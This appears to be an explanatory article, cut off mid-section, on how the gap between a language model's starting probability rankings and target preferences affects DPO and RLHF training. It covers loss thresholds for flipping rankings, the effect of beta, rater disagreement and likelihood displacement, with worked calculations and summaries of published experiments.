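# How the gap between a model's own judgements and the target preferences affects preference training

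## What is the gap between a model's judgements and the target preferences?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a prompt with two responses, mark one as better, and adjust the model to favour it. Over many thousands of prompts, this can make a chatbot more helpful, more cautious, or more inclined to one style or viewpoint. Earlier training has already made some responses probable and others very improbable, and this ranking may agree with the one the developers want or contradict it. The gap is the distance between the two rankings, and it greatly affects how much training the model needs to adopt the target preferences.

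### From pretraining to preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues set out in *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026):

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

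Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $T$ is the response's length in tokens, and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are its tokens in order. The model's parameters, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, producing a base model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) says that a model gets its broad command of language and knowledge of the world from this stage, and learns to follow instructions and behave helpfully in later ones. The problem with the base model is that people with all sorts of aims and skills wrote the text it learned from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A good model should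 know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest correction. Developers collect prompts with good responses and raise the probability of those responses by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the examples. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, name two drawbacks. Some preferences, such as a wish for less toxic text, are hard to express as a single correct response, and good examples are expensive. It is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one.

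A preference pair records such a comparison as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). If several people rate the pair, the majority decides which response counts as chosen, and $\alpha$ denotes the share of raters who picked it. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets either use one rater or publish only the majority's choice, so $\alpha$ is usually unknown. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model in training and off-policy if they come from another source, such as a different model or a human writer. *WildTrace* (2026) describes current recipes as typically starting with SFT and combining it with direct training on preference pairs and reinforcement learning.

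### Two ways to train on preferences

Comparisons have to become a number that training can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance of a rater choosing the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

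The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one has a reward higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate the hidden reward. Its parameters $\phi$ minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, which pushes the score of the chosen response above the score of the rejected one. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise is

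$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses from the model in training. It is zero when the two models' output distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

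The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises that drift. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, while a small one lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because the language model can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

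This objective has an exact solution for any reward function $r$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The best attainable model is therefore the reference model with each probability scaled up or down according to reward. A response that starts out far rarer than its rival can still overtake it, but only if its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, is large enough to make up the difference.

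Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from running that solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The term with $Z(x)$ would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on preference pairs alone:

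$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where $g_\theta(x,y) = \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ is a response's gain, the log of the factor by which training has raised its probability above the reference model's.

DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its original form, no sampling during training. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a recent model family, describes an online form in which the model being trained writes two responses per prompt and a reward model ranks them. The DPO loss falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with their likelihoods under the reference model. The reference model is therefore still the baseline for every pair, even though the explicit penalty is gone. Beta is the same coefficient as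 before. It sets how much a given relative gain counts, so with a larger beta, a smaller gain is enough to bring the loss down.

### What counts as the model's judgement

There are two quite different things that people could mean by a model's judgement, and researchers measure them differently.

One way to read a model's judgement is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. If $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is at least as large as $\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, the model ranks the pair correctly, and its ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from reward accuracy, a common benchmark figure. For a DPO model, reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has gained more log-probability than the rejected one since the start of training. A pair can therefore count as correct for reward accuracy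 but not for ranking accuracy, if the chosen response has gained more but is still less probable. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because users receive samples from the model itself, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Ranking accuracy is also affected by length, because each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than one. Long responses therefore look improbable however good they are, and chosen responses tend to be longer.

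The other sense is the stance a model expresses when asked. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ask models open questions on topics such as immigration and use a second model to classify each reply as support, neutral or oppose. They average the classifications over the questions on a topic to get a stance distribution.

These two readings can disagree. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared them for linguistic knowledge. To test grammar, a researcher can check whether the model gives a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical one, or can ask the model about the sentences. Asking gave worse results, and the two methods agreed less as the wording of the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch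 between the answers a model generates and its verdicts on those answers, both in question answering and in tasks about word meaning. Neither study concerns values or preferences, so extending the results to opinions is an inference, though a plausible one. Such a mismatch would matter here because DPO acts directly on the probabilities of particular responses, while developers often care about what the model says when asked. With off-policy pairs, the model might almost never write either response, in which case knowing which one it finds more probable reveals little about its usual answer.

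### Four measures of the gap

Suppose a question has exactly two possible answers, A and B. The target is A, but the reference model gives A a probability of 0.001 and B a probability of 0.999. With only two answers, the two senses of judgement agree, since the probabilities rank B first and the model nearly always answers B when asked. Later in the example, a warm start (a round of SFT before preference training) will raise the probability of A to 0.1.

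For a single pair the natural measure is the reference log-ratio,

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

which is positive when the model starts with the wrong ranking. In the example $c$ is the natural logarithm of 0.999/0.001, or about 6.9. Wrong starting rankings are common. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, computed the same quantity with the sign reversed on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Even with a reference model that had already been through preference training, about 45% of pairs had the rejected response ahead. They compared whole-response probabilities, so length may account for part of that figure.

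Reinforcement learning works from the responses the model samples, so the useful measure is the reward standard deviation, which is how much the reward varies among the model's responses to one prompt. Razin and colleagues note that it tends to be small when training is meant to reverse an existing behaviour, because nearly every response earns the same poor reward. It is also small when nearly every response is excellent, so a small standard deviation indicates a gap only when the average reward is low.

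The coverage coefficient compares the reference model with a good policy $\pi^*$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) defines it for one prompt as

$$C^{\pi^*}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

and it grows as the good policy's responses become rarer under the reference model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest such ratio in place of the average, and interpret it as roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference model before a high reward turns up by chance.

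For expressed values, the measure is a distance between the model's stance distribution and the target distribution. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) describes total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each stance's shares in the two distributions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it treats a move from support to neutral the same as a move from support to oppose. Wasserstein distance counts the longer move as a larger difference, and *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) uses it to compare models' opinions with those of survey respondents. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) defines its alignment problem as reducing such a distance.

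### Slow learning and a wrong destination

Training can be inefficient in at least three ways: it may need more parameter updates, more labelled comparisons, or more sampled responses, most of them useless. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) are concerned with the second in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, where they define sample efficiency as the number of samples required to come close to the reward of a good policy. These three quantities can change separately. For example, a developer can run DPO repeatedly on a fixed set of pairs, which adds updates but no labels. An algorithm can also draw many responses from the model and submit only a few for scoring, so Foster and colleagues count draws and requests for feedback separately. They regard feedback as often the scarcer resource, because human labels and formal checks take time and money.

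A separate problem is that the optimum of the training objective may itself have the wrong ranking, in which case no budget is big enough. Chen and colleagues combine the exact solution above with the Bradley-Terry model and obtain, for a perfectly trained model,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

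where $\alpha$ is now the true share of people who prefer $y_w$. After taking logarithms, the chosen response comes out ahead only if $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$ exceeds $\beta c$. A narrow majority, a strong tie to the reference model and a badly wrong starting ranking all work against it. Further updates then carry the model towards an optimum that still favours the rejected response, and the developer has to change $\beta$, the reference model or the objective. If everyone prefers A, on the other hand, $\alpha$ is 1 and the ratio is infinite, so any failure to learn A is a failure of speed. One rater's vote for A does not establish unanimity, as Chen and colleagues warn.

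They also estimated which problem dominates in practice by comparing the ranking accuracy of released models with the accuracy that perfect optimisation would give. Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open model trained with DPO, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set, while perfect optimisation would have given at least 90% for every value of $\beta$ they tried. Most of that model's shortfall therefore comes from training stopping short of the optimum, since the optimum itself would misrank at most a tenth of the pairs.

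## Why does direct preference optimisation rarely reverse a ranking the model starts with?

The DPO loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, regardless of which started out more probable. A model can therefore improve on a pair for thousands of updates and still give the rejected response more probability, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Chen and colleagues calculated how far the loss has to fall before a ranking flips, then counted how often rankings flipped in training. Their models are now old and small, but the algebra applies to DPO with models of any size. Two groups studied the problem again in 2026 with somewhat newer models.

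### How far the loss has to fall

Let $h$ be the relative gain, $g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)$, which is how much more log-probability the chosen response has gained than the rejected one since training began. The DPO loss on a single pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

Training normally starts from an exact copy of the reference model, so $h$ is zero on every pair. The initial loss is therefore $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether the model's ranking is right, slightly wrong or badly wrong.

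If the chosen response starts out behind by $c$ in log-probability, then after a relative gain of $h$ it is behind by $c - h$. It catches up when $h$ reaches $c$. Because the loss falls whenever $h$ rises, Chen and colleagues can state the same condition as a threshold. The model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any loss below 0.69 is low enough to ensure that the trained model does too. If the reference model ranks it wrongly, the threshold drops as $c$ grows. In the two-answer example, where $c$ is 6.9, a beta of 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.41. With the same beta and $c$ at 50, it is 0.0067, about a hundredth of the starting loss. The loss can reach the threshold even if the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a sufficiently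 larger factor.

A $c$ of 50 means odds of more than $10^{21}$ to 1 against the chosen response. Odds this extreme are possible because responses run to hundreds of tokens and small differences add up. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the log-ratios that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from 2024, gives to pairs in a preference dataset, and found a standard deviation of about 47.

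One of the hardest pairs that Chen and colleagues print shows where such numbers come from. It comes from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons between two chatbot replies to the same conversation. The user has just said that they will check whether a VPN provider is trustworthy. The chosen reply is over a hundred words of advice on comparing providers, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The value of $c$ is 457.6, most of which must come from the difference in length. With a beta of 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the ranking flipped. The loss started at 0.69 and was 3.05 at the best checkpoint of their training runs, so training had shifted the model further towards the rejected reply.

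Chen and colleagues extend the result to identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO whose loss is smallest when the relative gain equals a fixed target. If $c$ exceeds that target, a model with zero loss always ranks the pair wrongly.

### An update weight that fades too soon

A distant threshold would matter less if training kept pushing equally hard until the model reached it. The derivative of the loss gives the strength of the push. Each gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that raises $h$, multiplied by the learning rate and by the update weight

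$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so their log-ratios cancel, $h$ is zero, and the weight is $\beta/2$ for every pair, however the reference model ranks it. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the same result, with every pair starting at a margin ($\beta h$) of zero and a sigmoid factor of one half. Two other papers make claims that don't hold at the first update. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) says that a wrong ranking in the reference model shifts a pair towards the flat part of the sigmoid, where gradients are small. Yang and colleagues likewise describe the gradient as small when the reference model is badly wrong, although the gradient formula they print gives a sigmoid factor of one half for every pair at that point.

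Reversing a ranking gets harder as training proceeds, because a pair's weight shrinks according to how far the pair has moved, regardless of how far it still has to go. With a beta of 0.1, a pair that starts at $c = 6.9$ still has two thirds of its original weight when its ranking flips, while a pair that starts at $c = 50$ has about a seventy-fifth.

Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. In their worked example, beta is 1 and the chosen response starts 3 behind the rejected one in log-probability. By the time training has cut the deficit to 1, the sigmoid factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the model still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. A pair that the model ranked correctly from the start, but on which it has made no progress, keeps its factor of 0.5, so it gets about four times the weight of the misranked pair in the same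 batch.

### Two opposite effects of beta

A toy calculation shows how these pieces combine. Take the two-answer example and suppose the model has a single parameter, the log of A's probability over B's. Every rater prefers A. Train by gradient descent in very small steps, and let training time be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The relative gain then grows at a rate equal to the update weight, $\beta/(1+e^{\beta h})$, and the time it takes to go from 0 to $c$ is

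$$T = \int_0^c \frac{1+e^{\beta h}}{\beta}\,dh = \frac{c}{\beta} + \frac{e^{\beta c}-1}{\beta^2}$$

For the example's $c$ of 6.9, and for a much worse start, the formula gives these times until the ranking flips:

| Beta | Time when $c = 6.9$ | Time when $c = 50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,406 | 11,487 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 15,241 |
| 1 | 1,005 | about $5 \times 10^{21}$ |

Reversing a ranking takes longer if beta is too small or too large. Beta multiplies every update, so a small beta makes all of them small. It also sets how quickly the weight fades as the pair improves, so with a large beta the weight is almost zero by the time the ranking is close to flipping. The time is shortest when beta equals $2/c$, which is 0.29 for the example and 0.04 for the pair with $c$ at 50. Even then, the time is about $2.1c^2$, so doubling the starting deficit quadruples it. A real dataset contains pairs with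 $c$ anywhere from below zero to several hundred, so no single beta suits them all.

This illustration leaves out several features of real training. In a real network, pairs share parameters, so an update for one pair can help or hurt another. Probability can also move to responses outside the pair. And developers rarely use plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues ran DPO with RMSProp, and Yuan and colleagues with AdamW. Both optimisers divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so multiplying all gradients by the same beta changes the steps little. Most of the slowdown from a small beta should therefore disappear, while the early fading caused by a large beta remains.

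If so, lowering beta should make rankings easier to reverse. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried five values of beta from 0.1 down to 0.005 on two models with 7 billion parameters. In both models, ranking accuracy rose with each reduction.

### When raters disagree

The toy model assumes that all raters agree. When they disagree, even a perfectly trained model ranks the pair correctly only if the rater term, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, exceeds $c$.

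Suppose 60% of raters prefer A and beta is 0.1. The rater term is then about 4.1, below the 6.9 needed to reverse the ranking, and the perfectly trained model gives A a probability of only about 5%. If 70% prefer A, the rater term is about 8.5 and the probability is about 83%. Reversing the ranking takes a majority of about two thirds at this beta, 99.9% at a beta of 1, and only 52% at a beta of 0.01. A smaller beta always helps here, unlike in the calculation of training time.

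Yang and colleagues estimate that even the optimum of direct preference optimisation would misrank 45.5% of pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1. That is probably too high. The rater term averaged only 0.20 in their data, while the starting log-ratios had a spread of 47, so the estimate is in effect a count of the pairs that the model misranks to begin with. At this beta, an average of 0.20 would also mean that raters split 50.5 to 49.5 on a typical pair. It is more likely that the reward scores were on too small a scale for the Bradley-Terry model.

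Chen and colleagues find that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, assuming the data contain the true proportion of raters who prefer each response. Usually, though, the data record only a single winner per pair. The DPO loss then keeps falling as $h$ grows without limit, so, as Yang and colleagues argue, DPO keeps pushing towards the correct ranking in cases where the RLHF optimum would stop short of it. When DPO leaves a ranking wrong on such data, it is mostly because training was too slow or ended too early.

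### What happened to wrong rankings in training

Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 (2019), Pythia 2.8B (2023) and Llama 2 7B (2023). They trained each model with SFT and then DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds. GPT-2 and Pythia trained for five epochs and Llama 2 for one. During DPO, they tracked 1,000 randomly sampled training pairs and sorted each pair by whether the reference model had ranked it correctly and whether the current model did.

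Chen and colleagues report one Pythia run in detail. At the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started with the wrong ranking had flipped. The loss had fallen mostly because the model was widening the likelihood gap between responses in pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The 10% figure comes from that run, but they say their main results held across all three models and all seeds, though they used only one dataset.

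One would expect late improvement if wrong rankings are slow to reverse. A developer can't fix the problem simply by training for longer, because the extra updates that flip the remaining pairs also worsen performance on new pairs.

Released models show little sign of reversal either. Tulu 2 7B, an open model from 2023, had a ranking accuracy of 46.7% on HH-RLHF test pairs before DPO and 46.1% after it. Zephyr 7B's accuracy went from 46.2% to 46.5%. The models may not have been trained on HH-RLHF, so a failure to generalise could partly explain these numbers.

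Chen and colleagues compared the ranking accuracy of four models (Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat) with the accuracy perfect training would give. They used the AlpacaFarm validation set because it has four votes per pair, which show how divided the raters were. The models ranked between 40% and 42% of pairs correctly. Correcting for length, by averaging log-probability per token, raised this to 53% or 54%, slightly better than chance. The ideal accuracy depends on beta, which is not always known for released models, so they computed it for five values between 0.01 and 10 and took the median. Actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below that median, with the smallest shortfall for Gemma after the length correction.

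The exact size of the gap is somewhat doubtful. The 90% minimum for Zephyr is supposed to hold even at a beta of 10, where a unanimous vote, which Chen and colleagues treat as a preference probability of about 99.9%, only doubles the odds of the chosen response. Zephyr's SFT model ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly, so doubling the odds could raise that to 90% only if nearly all its mistakes were by small margins, and log-ratios between whole responses are seldom that small. At a beta of 0.1, the same vote multiplies the odds by around $10^{30}$, enough to correct most pairs. A large gap at ordinary settings is therefore believable, but the median could easily be too high.

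### How much of this is the reference model's fault

Yuan and colleagues ran the cleanest test so far of whether premature satisfaction causes the problem. They modified DPO to treat the reference model as neutral on the pairs it misranks, and left the method unchanged for all other pairs. The sigmoid factor for a misranked pair then starts above one half and stays there until the pair flips. They used both methods to train the same SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, with identical settings. Ranking accuracy on the evaluation pairs was 55.9% after ordinary DPO and 60.4% after the modified version.

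So the fading weight does make rankings harder to correct, but removing it still left almost 40% of pairs wrong. In the toy calculation, removing it cuts the time to flip a pair with $c$ at 50 from 15,241 to about 600 when beta is 0.1. The real improvement of 4.5 points is modest by comparison. Most of the remaining errors must have other causes. Likely ones are the short training (one pass through the data in the main experiments), interference between pairs, and the difficulty of carrying a ranking over to pairs the model hasn't seen.

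Yang and colleagues deliberately made the starting model worse by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of a preference dataset. They then ran DPO on the remaining pairs with the correct labels. The share of pairs with the wrong starting ranking rose from 53% when they used 20% of the dataset for fine-tuning to 60% when they used 40%. During DPO, the share of pairs that had improved but not yet flipped first rose and then fell, but many pairs stopped improving just before their ranking flipped.

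The DPO models also wrote worse responses than models trained from the same corrupted versions with a modified loss that requires a larger gain on each pair. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a fixed reference model, the DPO models won 15% to 17% of comparisons after a correction for length, while the models trained with the modified loss won 24% to 28%. However, the DPO results did not worsen steadily as corruption increased. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence about rankings than the stalled pairs, because more corruption also left fewer pairs for DPO, and because fine-tuning on bad responses teaches a model to write badly as well as to rank badly.

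### Ranking accuracy and response quality

The strongest reason not to worry about DPO's failure to reverse rankings is that people use chatbots to write responses, not to rank them. Chen and colleagues note that a model could become excellent at classifying the preference data and still write poor text. To see how ranking accuracy relates to writing quality, they had GPT-4 compare 500 of the Pythia model's responses with those of the reference model at various stages of DPO. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response. Later, the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept falling.

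Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the reference model's influence directly. They multiplied the reference-model term $c$ in the loss by a factor $\gamma$, where 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0 removes the reference model, and values above 1, up to 2, strengthen its influence. A smaller $\gamma$ makes rankings easier to flip, but it also lets the model's parameters move further from their starting values. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together only while the parameters stayed fairly close to those values. Chen and colleagues suspect that training too hard on the preference pairs damages the language ability the model gained in pretraining, but they did not test this.

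Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off at different values of beta. They scored models by length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and calculated ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

| Beta | Mistral 7B, ranking accuracy | Mistral 7B, win rate | Tulu 2 7B, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 43.5% | 7.6% | 43.9% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.0% | 46.2% | 9.4% |
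| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.3% | 48.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.1% | 53.6% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.4% | 68.0% | degenerate output |

With a beta of 0.1, DPO nearly doubled Mistral's win rate while its ranking accuracy stayed below 50%, so a model can evidently get much better at answering without reversing many rankings. The models with the highest ranking accuracy wrote worse responses than the models before them in the table, and Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text. Liu and colleagues found that a small beta also led to very large changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, which they consider a likely source of the instability.

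Concentrating on the pairs that a model gets wrong may not even help. *FocalPO* (2025) reports worse results than ordinary DPO when wrongly ranked pairs got extra weight, and better results when correctly ranked pairs did. Yuan and colleagues, however, strengthened updates on misranked pairs, and their model beat the DPO model in 55.9% of direct comparisons. These results don't necessarily conflict, because *FocalPO* judges pairs by relative gain, as reward accuracy does, while Yuan and colleagues use the reference model's ranking. Training can easily be making good progress on a pair that the reference model misranks.

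Bad labels could explain why some pairs are hard to learn and why forcing the model to learn them does harm. Chen and colleagues noticed that the chosen response was clearly better in most of the pairs that were easy to learn. Yuan and colleagues concede that when a label is wrong and the reference model disagrees with it, their method may amplify the error.

A wrong ranking matters most when the model is likely to write the two responses itself. In the two-answer example, the model will answer B more than half the time until the ranking flips.

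## What happens when the preferred responses are improbable under the model?

With off-policy pairs, the model in training may be very unlikely to write either response. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, measured this for Baichuan2-33B on mathematics problems. The model's own solutions had an average token probability of about 70%, and the dataset's reference solutions about 24% (both are geometric means). At those averages, a 200-token solution has a probability of about $10^{-31}$ in the first case and $10^{-124}$ in the second. For such pairs, training has to make the chosen response more probable as well as flip the ranking, but the DPO loss doesn't require that increase.

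### How the push depends on the starting probabilities

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, treat the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses as two coordinates and calculate how steeply the loss changes along each. With $w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, the update weight from before, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{w}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{w}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

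The weight is the same in both, so the rarer response gets the larger push. With a beta of 0.1, $w$ is 0.05 at the first update, which gives these values:

| Starting position | Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Push up on chosen | Push down on rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rejected response is common | 0.001 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.06 |
| Both are common | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
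| Only the chosen response is common | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 50 |
| Both are rare | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50 | 50 |

If the model often produces the rejected response but rarely the chosen one, Feng and colleagues expect the chosen response to become more likely quickly while the rejected one barely changes. If only the chosen response is common, training mostly suppresses the rejected response, which the model already rarely produced. If both are common, training pushes only weakly on each and learning may stall. If both are rare, as with pairs from another source, much of the training goes into making the rejected response even rarer. They think poor SFT is likely to leave both responses common or both rare, and they use this to explain why DPO depends so heavily on the SFT before it.

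However, they say in one passage that the probability of a rare chosen response rises rapidly, and in another that DPO may be unable to raise it quickly. The slopes support the first claim, but training doesn't change probabilities directly. A language model computes a score for each option, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. A small rise in a rare option's logit raises its probability by roughly the size of that rise times the probability itself. This factor cancels the division by $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ in the slope, so the push on the logit is $w$ whether the response is common or rare. Yan and colleagues likewise find that the pushes on individual tokens of the chosen and rejected responses are similar in size.

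A rare response therefore gains log-probability no faster than a common one, and it needs a much larger gain to become likely. If its probability is one in a million and its log-probability rises by 1, its probability is still only 2.7 in a million.

Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the chosen one, with each probability measured relative to the reference model. For raw probabilities, the gradient is larger for the rejected response only when the chosen response is already more probable than the rejected one. For logits, the two gradients are equal in size. They ran no experiments, so their analysis leaves open why the probability of the chosen response so often fails to rise in practice.

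### How a chosen response can lose probability

The chosen response can become less probable while the loss falls, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement.

Suppose a prompt has four one-word answers. The model outputs Yes 90% of the time, No 4%, Never 4% and Maybe 2%. In the preference pair, No is chosen and Never is rejected. The table shows three possible results of one large update, all with a relative gain of 1 and therefore the same DPO loss.

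| Answer | Start | Each logit moves separately | Never is pushed down, with no push on No | The answers share one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 4% | 6.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Never (rejected) | 4% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Yes | 90% | 89.1% | 96.6% | 98.4% |
| Maybe | 2% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

If training can move each logit separately, DPO raises the logit of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 0.5, and leaves the other two unchanged. This makes "No" more probable, as the developer intended.

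If training only pushes Never down, gradient descent on its log-probability lowers its logit by 0.96 and raises every other logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, by 0.90 for Yes, 0.04 for No and 0.02 for Maybe. After the softmax, Yes has nearly all the probability, and No has lost more than half of its own even though training didn't push it down directly. This is called the squeezing effect: pushing down an improbable response concentrates probability on the response that was already most probable. The effect depends on the rejected response being improbable. If Never had started at 90%, the same push would have made all the other answers more probable.

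Displacement can also happen because a network computes its logits from shared internal features. Suppose training can change only one feature, which measures how affirmative an answer is, and the answers score 1 for Yes, 0 for Maybe, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Because No is less negative than Never, training can widen No's lead over Never only by pushing the model towards affirmative answers. Increasing the feature by 1 adds 1 to the logit of Yes, subtracts 1 from that of No and subtracts 2 from that of Never. No is now 2.7 times as likely as Never, but the model almost always answers Yes.

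None of this can happen with only two possible answers, because A gains whatever B loses.

### Similar responses or squeezed probabilities?

Researchers disagree about which mechanism is responsible. Ren and Sutherland (2025) blame the push against rejected responses. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), Ren and Sutherland show at the level of single tokens, on Pythia and Qwen models, that this push dominates DPO's gradient and concentrates probability on the most likely token at each position.

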